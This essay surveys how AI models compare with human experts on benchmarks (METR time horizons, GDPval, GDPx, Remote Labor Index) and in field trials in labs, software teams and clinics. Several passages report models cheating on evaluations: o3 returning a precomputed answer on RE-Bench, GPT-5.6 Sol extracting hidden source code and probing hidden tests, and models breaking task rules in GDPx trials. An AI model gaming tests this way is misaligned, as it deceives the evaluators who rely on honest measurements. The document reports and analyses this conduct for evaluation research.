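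On the day of Alpöge's announcement, news broke of a draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. The manuscript is about 940 pages long, takes a completely different approach and uses no AI. Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps. If the draft is correct, one person working alone was able to prove the hypothesis, and the comparison becomes one of speed, between the almost 12 years Masullo has spent on it and the six weeks in Alpöge's timeline.

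## Long tasks and professional work judged by experts

Professionals spend most of their time on tasks larger than an exam question and more ordinary than an unsolved problem, such as speeding up a slow program or turning a folder of spreadsheets into a report. These tasks have many acceptable results, some better than others, so an answer key is of little use. Researchers compare models with experts on such work in two main ways. They can give both the same open-ended task and the same number of hours, then score the results, or they can ask other experts to compare two finished pieces of work without knowing who made them.

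### RE-Bench and the eight-hour crossover

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, used the first method in RE-Bench, published in November 2024. The benchmark has seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. On each task, the starting solution scored 0 and a strong solution that METR had prepared scored 1.

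| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best models scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high as the best models |

The 2024 models, including o1-preview, wrote and tested code much faster than people, so they were well ahead while the experts were still learning the task. The experts' scores kept rising after the models' scores levelled off.

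METR's 32-hour score for humans is the best of four eight-hour attempts, and its score for the models is the best of many short ones. Keeping the best attempt is fairer here than on an exam, because anyone can time two programs and see which is faster.

METR later added the RE-Bench tasks to a larger collection, which it uses to estimate the length of tasks that models can handle. Its estimates for the leading models passed eight hours in early 2026, so experts probably now need well over eight hours to overtake them on tasks like these. The scores have also become harder to trust. In 2025, METR reported that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, in one case by returning an answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

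### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* divides the calculation into three steps. METR first times skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates how the model's chance of success depends on how long a task takes people, and finally finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

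Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of three lengths.

| Time a person needs | Model's successes | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 of 10 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 5 of 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 2 of 10 | 1 to 4 |

If a model's 50% horizon is h hours, its success rate on a task that takes a person t hours might be h / (h + t). The odds of success then fall by a factor of four whenever the human time quadruples, so a model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. METR's logistic curve has this general form, although the factor differs from model to model.

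A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person two hours, so an employer can't safely hand it every such task. The model itself may finish such a task in a few minutes.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, about 40 minutes for o1, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

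### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, and the best models can now do many of them.

In the invented example, suppose a better model solves eight of the ten 8-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. If the curve keeps the same shape, the model's horizon is 4 × 8 = 32 hours, although it hasn't attempted any task longer than 8 hours. If it solves nine, the horizon is 9 × 8 = 72 hours, so one extra success more than doubles the estimate.

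METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." As Lee notes, the model is clearly better than its predecessors, but the interval is too wide to show how much better.

In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores runs that involve cheating.

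| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for deciding whether the model did the work. But a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so the 11.3-hour horizon may understate its ability. Counting the same runs as successes gives a horizon of nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. That probably overstates its ability, because finding a hidden answer requires different skills from working one out.

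Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids both errors but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It inferred from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

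### The human hours behind the horizon

The human times are uncertain too. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. The average leaves out people who tried and failed, and including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, which matters more for forecasts, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger participants had taken the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

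Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is small and biased because METR drew it from its own peers. He also thinks the tasks are too unlike real work to reveal much. METR itself had listed several of the differences: a program can score every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. That goes a little too far, since a model that can't do well-defined software tasks is unlikely to manage messier ones. But success on METR's tasks is much weaker evidence that a model can do the messier work.

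The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

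Success on long tasks depends heavily on how precisely the task is specified. Epoch AI reports that current systems seem able to complete some software tasks that may take people weeks. These tasks have very exact requirements, so a model can repeatedly test and improve its program. The finding doesn't extend to work that involves deciding what to build.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, and models' time horizons kept growing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

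The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the proposals and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the models' training on problems with checkable answers. But these are only two tasks, and METR's staff may have judged the proposals partly by their own taste in evaluations.

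OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives comparable figures for the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. The type of work also mattered. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

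A success rate of 35% is surprisingly low if the best models have a horizon of a working week. With the curve from the invented example, a 40-hour horizon implies 87% success on six-hour tasks (40/46). Part of the explanation may be that the two organisations measure time differently. Naam (2026) explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR times people who have general skills but are new to the code, and that an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's researchers are ten times faster, METR's 40 hours would be only four hours for them, and the predicted success rate would be 40% (4/10), close to what OpenAI found.

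Naam finds a bigger gap at the stricter standard of 80% success. He estimates that OpenAI's agents meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates are extrapolated from a general index of model ability, so the exact ratios don't mean much. Real assignments can also fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or a broken tool, and a model that fails even a fifth of its short tasks in these ways can't reach 80% success on long ones. Naam tried to adjust for such failures at OpenAI, but his result still depends on how well he did so.

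### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

OpenAI used the second method, blind comparison, in GDPval, which it released in September 2025. The benchmark covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. OpenAI included only occupations it classed as mainly knowledge work, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks don't involve physical labour. The list includes software developers, lawyers and mechanical engineers, as well as concierges and supervisors of police officers.

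Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from work they had produced. The full set has at least 30 tasks per occupation, and OpenAI has published five from each, 220 in all. Each task is a written request, often with reference files, for work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's version with the human version, both unlabeled, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good.

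Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score when the benchmark launched. *GDPVAL* (2025), a blog post on the benchmark, reports that the model won or tied against the professionals 47.6% of the time. With 220 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the model could be slightly better or clearly worse than the professionals. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

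Graders may sometimes have guessed which version came from a model, since a style can be recognisable even without labels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, Claude's work stood out for its appearance and formatting, while GPT-5 was better on expertise and accuracy. An attractive layout can also make up for weak analysis even when the labels are removed, although clients presumably care about layout too.

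### How often the graders agree

GDPval's human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If one version in each pair is truly better, and each grader independently identifies it with the same probability, then a grader is right about 82% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71.

Such errors pull scores towards 50%. They would limit a model whose work was always better to about 82% and give one whose work was always worse about 18%. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, slightly above the maximum in this simple calculation, possibly because graders agree more often when the difference in quality is large and because ties count in the model's favour. Some of the disagreement between graders may not be error, since two good lawyers can reasonably prefer different briefs.

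Experts seem to agree more often when they judge specific points. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* has 1,100 questions in finance and law, each with an expert-written rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Two human experts applying the rubrics agreed 79.6% of the time. OpenAI's small model o4-mini, which does the grading, agreed with the experts 80.2% of the time. A rubric also shows what was wrong with an answer, unlike a simple preference. But the experts who write it have to anticipate what a good answer will contain, and a grader may have to penalise a sound approach that the rubric leaves out.

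### Why a 50% win rate isn't the same as doing the job

If two equally good accountants took the same test and the graders had to pick a winner, each would win about half the time, so a score of 50% suggests the model's work is about as good as a typical professional's. But 50% is only an approximate threshold, because GDPval's score includes ties and both accountants could score well above it.

The win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing versions are. Suppose an accountant and a model each prepare the same 20 reports, and the model's are better in ten cases. Its win rate is 50% whether its other ten reports are a little less polished but still usable, or two of them contain an error that leads to a fine.

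Someone therefore has to check the model's work. Suppose a professional takes seven hours to do a task and one hour to check a model's attempt, and can use half of the attempts. Checking each attempt and redoing the failures takes 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours on average, which saves 2.5 hours. If checking takes 3.5 hours, it saves no time. OpenAI claims that models do the tasks about 100 times faster than professionals, but that figure includes only the time the model runs, not the time people spend explaining the task and correcting the result.

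Finally, each GDPval task gives the model what it needs in the request and its files, and ends when the model hands in the result. An employee usually has to find out what the client wants, get information from colleagues, notice when the plan has changed and deal with objections to the first draft. GDPval also leaves out each occupation's physical tasks, which can make up as much as 40% of the job's tasks.

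### GDPx: the model has to find the facts

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 2 November 2026 as a replacement for GDPval. Its tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software. According to Under30CEO, one finance task simulates a private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior associate would.

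The best model completed about an eighth of the work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news article, gives scores and costs for the top three models.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |

Each score is an average over three attempts, with every field weighted equally. Some fields are graded pass or fail and others award partial credit, as menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains, so 12% isn't strictly a share of tasks completed. All the models scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore averaged about 15% in the other nine fields. When every model scores zero, the test can't show how close any of them came to succeeding.

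If we treat the score as a success rate anyway, one success costs about $430 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $150 with Gemini 4 Carbon. Both might be less than a specialist would charge for a day's work, but the buyer would also have to pay someone to find the one good result in every eight or nine.

Safety filters lowered some of the scores. Tamindir reports that GPT-6 Astra moves into first place when the results exclude cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the filters intervened. A refusal counts as a failure, which makes sense for a customer who wants the work done but not for a researcher measuring what the model can do. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, so cheating could affect scores here as it did in METR's tests.

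The GDPx scores also need a human comparison. Under30CEO's account gives no score for professionals under the same rules, and some professionals might also score well below 100%.

### The Remote Labor Index

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in areas such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken more than about 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours. The AI system received the client's brief and files, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as no worse than the freelancer's.

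The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of 240. Common problems included corrupt files, missing parts and work below a professional standard. Many projects required video, sound or 3D models, which were harder for AI systems than the documents and spreadsheets that make up much of GDPval. The 2.5% result is from 2025 and does not measure the performance of models released a year later.

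### How one model can score 71% and under 24%

The three benchmarks differ in several ways at once.

| | GDPval | GDPx | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 7 hours of a professional's time on average | Up to 8 hours of the model's running time | Median of 11.5 hours of a freelancer's time |
| Context | In the request and attached files | Often spread over many files | In the client's brief and files |
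| Standard | As good as one professional's version, or better | Set separately for each field | Acceptable to a client and as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 12% | 2.5% |

The eight-hour limit on GDPx applies to the model, which can write code or read documents much faster than a person. GDPx tasks may therefore represent more than a day of human work, so they could be longer than GDPval's despite the similar numbers in the first row.

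Better models can't explain the pattern, because GDPx is the newest of the three and its best score is far below GDPval's. GPT-5.2 provides a more direct comparison. It won or tied 70.9% of the time on GDPval in December 2025. A month later, it scored below 24% on *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 professional tasks that require a model to work with realistic files and tools, where Gemini 3 Flash had the top score of 24.0%. Both tests include legal and business work, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the context the model has to find and the standard it has to meet.

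The grading standard alone can greatly change how capable a model appears. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model and a professional each meet any one of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. Graders who compare their work will find the two about equally good, but if passing requires meeting all 20, each will pass only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A low score on a strict test is therefore evidence that the model can't yet work unsupervised, but it isn't evidence that experts are better unless they have taken the same test and passed more often.

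GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use a professional's work as the standard for judging models, but they don't measure how often a second professional would match it. OpenAI could measure this fairly easily on GDPval by having two professionals do each task, mixing the second one's work in with the models', and having the graders compare all of it with the first professional's.

### Who publishes the tests

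OpenAI chose GDPval's tasks and scoring rule, and it sells the kind of system that GDPval presents favorably. But it published results in which a competitor's model ranked first, which suggests that it didn't design the test around its own models.

The 14 firms that wrote the GDPx tasks sell training data to AI companies, according to Tamindir, and Scale AI is in the same business. When current models fail a test, it is easier to sell data that might help them pass, so the firms have a reason to prefer difficult tasks over typical ones. The low scores could still be correct. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose work passed its quality checks on the first try. It also criticises GDPval because the graders agreed only 71% of the time, which is a fair point but would be stronger with an equivalent figure for GDPx.

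METR doesn't sell models, but it depends on developers for access to them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report before METR could publish it. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information.

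## Whether higher test scores carry over to practice

On a written test, the model gets a complete question and a grader reads its answer. In practice, a person usually has to notice the problem, describe it to the model, judge the reply and act on it, and a failure at any of these steps can keep a good answer from being used. Even GDPval, whose tasks come from real jobs, leaves out most of these steps.

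Researchers have measured how much these models help in a laboratory, in software teams and in clinics. The gains are mostly smaller than the test scores would suggest, and some studies found none. The gap could arise because the model lacks context, or because the user lacks physical skill or misuses the model's advice. Checking the output may also take up the time saved, or another step may limit the result. Trials are slow, so many tested models that developers have since replaced.

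### Novices in a biology laboratory

o3 outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so models like it might help untrained people do laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

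Half of the participants could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, with the safety filters switched off, while the other half had only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks in a laboratory, without any teaching, on five tasks that together imitate part of a virologist's work. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

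The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65, and nearly all of it comes from the two small success counts, 4 and 5. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

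After seeing these results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices would succeed at a task using the internet alone, an estimated 28% would succeed with an AI model (interval 15% to 52%). Pooling adds data from the easier tasks, but the interval is still wide because the estimate is for new people on a new task, and five tasks give only a rough measure of how much the effect varies between tasks.

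Some of the other results also favour the models. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because someone who drops out at an early step also counts as missing every later one. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and these users.

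The trial's results are consistent with o3's lead over the virologists. The written test compares a model with an expert on the same question, while the trial compares novices using a model with novices using a search engine. A model could know more than any virologist and still add little if the internet already supplies most of what a beginner can use. Experts also wrote the test's questions, and they know what to ask and which terms to use. A beginner may not know which question matters, or may fail to recognise a wrong answer.

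In 2025, OpenAI applied stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, without waiting for a trial like this one. That seems sensible because this trial, though the largest of its kind, could rule out little.

### Developers who felt faster

Software is easier to study, because developers already use models every day. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks from mature projects they had known for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools, mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

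Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The slowdown may be specific to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code extremely well. The mistaken belief is probably the more lasting result, because it casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

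METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

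A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each, a saving of 26% overall. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away more of the people who disliked working without AI. Time was also hard to record because some developers did unrelated work while an agent was running. The randomised design, which made the first trial convincing, is becoming difficult to use with people who have reorganised their work around the tools.

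Surveys rely on people's own estimates, which may be inaccurate. METR (2026) reported in May that the technical workers it surveyed thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. In March 2025, METR was also running a trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. The two results could both be right, because the survey covered different people and measured perceived value rather than speed. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, possibly because they remembered the trial.

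### More code, and more of it to review

Records of finished work depend less on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are sets of proposed code changes that colleagues review before the changes join the main code. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, when the newest model in use was Claude Opus 4.6.

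The company reached its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised pull requests by 46%. However, developers weren't randomly assigned the tools, and two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted put the average gain at 14% and 18%. The 18% estimate isn't statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI use probably increased pull requests, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

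The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests weren't just old ones cut into pieces. The number per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with automatic reviews rose from 19% to 84%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also suggests that each AI-written change can need more attention, citing an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

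This is the best evidence that checking limits the gains from AI. The company partly avoided that limit by checking less, and so far this seems to have done no harm, because the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones didn't rise. But people only undo code when they notice a problem, and code that nobody understands may be hard to change years later.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to installable software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

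| Measure | Activity relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step from commits to releases, with commits rising by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other.

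Suppose code C and human effort H matter equally, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and tripling it raises output by 24%. Under these assumptions, a better coding model can't raise output by more than 26% unless it also takes over some of the human part. The equal weights are invented, and the real model has several such steps in a row.

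Releases are an imperfect measure because developers may put more changes into each one. But Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had grown across four app marketplaces, while their total use in the first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good, or users haven't found them yet. The data leave out most software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

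A third dataset supports the same conclusion. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* covers 160,000 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' output by only 3.6%. Experienced programmers received nearly all of the benefit. But at He and colleagues' company, junior and senior engineers gained by similar amounts, so it isn't clear how much the user's expertise matters.

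### Six days on an unpublished research question

If an agent does the whole job, reviewers and users can't be the cause of a shortfall. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a close version of this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computers to write its own paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

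The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The organisers stepped in only for things like a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Both papers failed anyway, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the original authors' but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which rejected successive drafts, often for the same reasons the experts later gave. They responded mainly by adding caveats.

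The grading may be biased, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had spent months on that question, so the study doesn't show how the agents compare with people given the same six days. NeurIPS also rejects most human submissions. But these papers weren't close to acceptance, and repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same faults.

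The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had the knowledge and technical skill, but they were poor at judging when a result was worth having and when to start again. Most benchmarks don't test this ability. The study included only two questions, so it can't show how common this weakness is or how much of the research at AI companies depends on such judgement.

### Clinicians with a model in the record system

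o1-preview often beat physicians at diagnosis in the written comparisons by Brodeur and colleagues. The strongest trial of patient outcomes took place in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year medical diploma, to use the clinics' record system with or without a language model that warned them about possible mistakes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

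Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585, respectively. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect where patients were treated. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it isn't statistically significant.

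Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the likely effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. There was little room for a larger benefit because about 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure. Even perfect advice could have helped only the remaining 2%, and some of those failures would have been unrelated to the consultation.

The recorded care did improve with AI. Experts who read 2,000 of the records judged the treatment plan appropriate more often in the AI group, with odds 1.7 times as high. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) had earlier tested an almost identical tool in 39,849 visits to the same network of clinics. Clinicians using it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of its authors work for OpenAI, and most of the others are from the clinics' operator.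 The later trial supports the finding that the tool improves care, but it did not show that patients were noticeably better off within two weeks.

Clinicians also did not use all of the tool's advice. In 1,000 cases where the tool raised its most serious alert, experts rated its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, 92% of the time. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4%.

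A trial at two clinics in Nigeria instead used each patient as their own comparison. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers write a care plan and then revise it after feedback from a model. Clinic physicians saw the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Those two facts alone are weak evidence of benefit, since the developers in METR's study also liked tools that were slowing them down.

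### Patients who ask a model themselves

Members of the public did worse with models than without them in one respect. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had to consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever method they normally would, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge.

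Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The groups with models chose what to do next about as well as the control group.

Bean and colleagues also read what the models had told people, which makes it possible to see where the answers went missing.

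| Stage | A relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies to a real user | about 69% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 points, happened because users and models failed to exchange the necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the user's first message left out something important. The second drop, of at least 34 points, happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, but only a third of all suggestions were correct, and users were barely better than chance at choosing among them.

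The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than a person working from a script. None of the three models was a reasoning model, and a newer model might ask better questions and offer fewer wrong suggestions. But the gap between 95% and 34% can't be due to the models' age, because both figures come from the same models.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Language models playing patients got better results than the real participants, and their scores were only weakly related to the participants' scores.

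### Context, user error and physical skill

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined 178 failures by language models that reviewed the medicines of real patients in Britain. Failures to reason about the patient's situation outnumbered factual errors by six to one, so the models usually had the relevant drug facts right but applied them badly. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks miss such failures because experts have already assembled a complete history, whereas a real patient's history is incomplete and changes over time.

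Context may also matter in software. At He and colleagues' company, developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. This may be because old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

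The Kenyan clinicians often ignored good advice, but clinicians also accept bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics in which a model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those visits, or nearly one visit in 20 overall, although no patient came to harm as a result. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions before and after seeing a model's answer, without knowing that some of its answers were wrong. They became more accurate overall but also adopted some of the model's errors. More training in using models might help, but telling good advice from bad requires much of the knowledge that the user wanted from the model.

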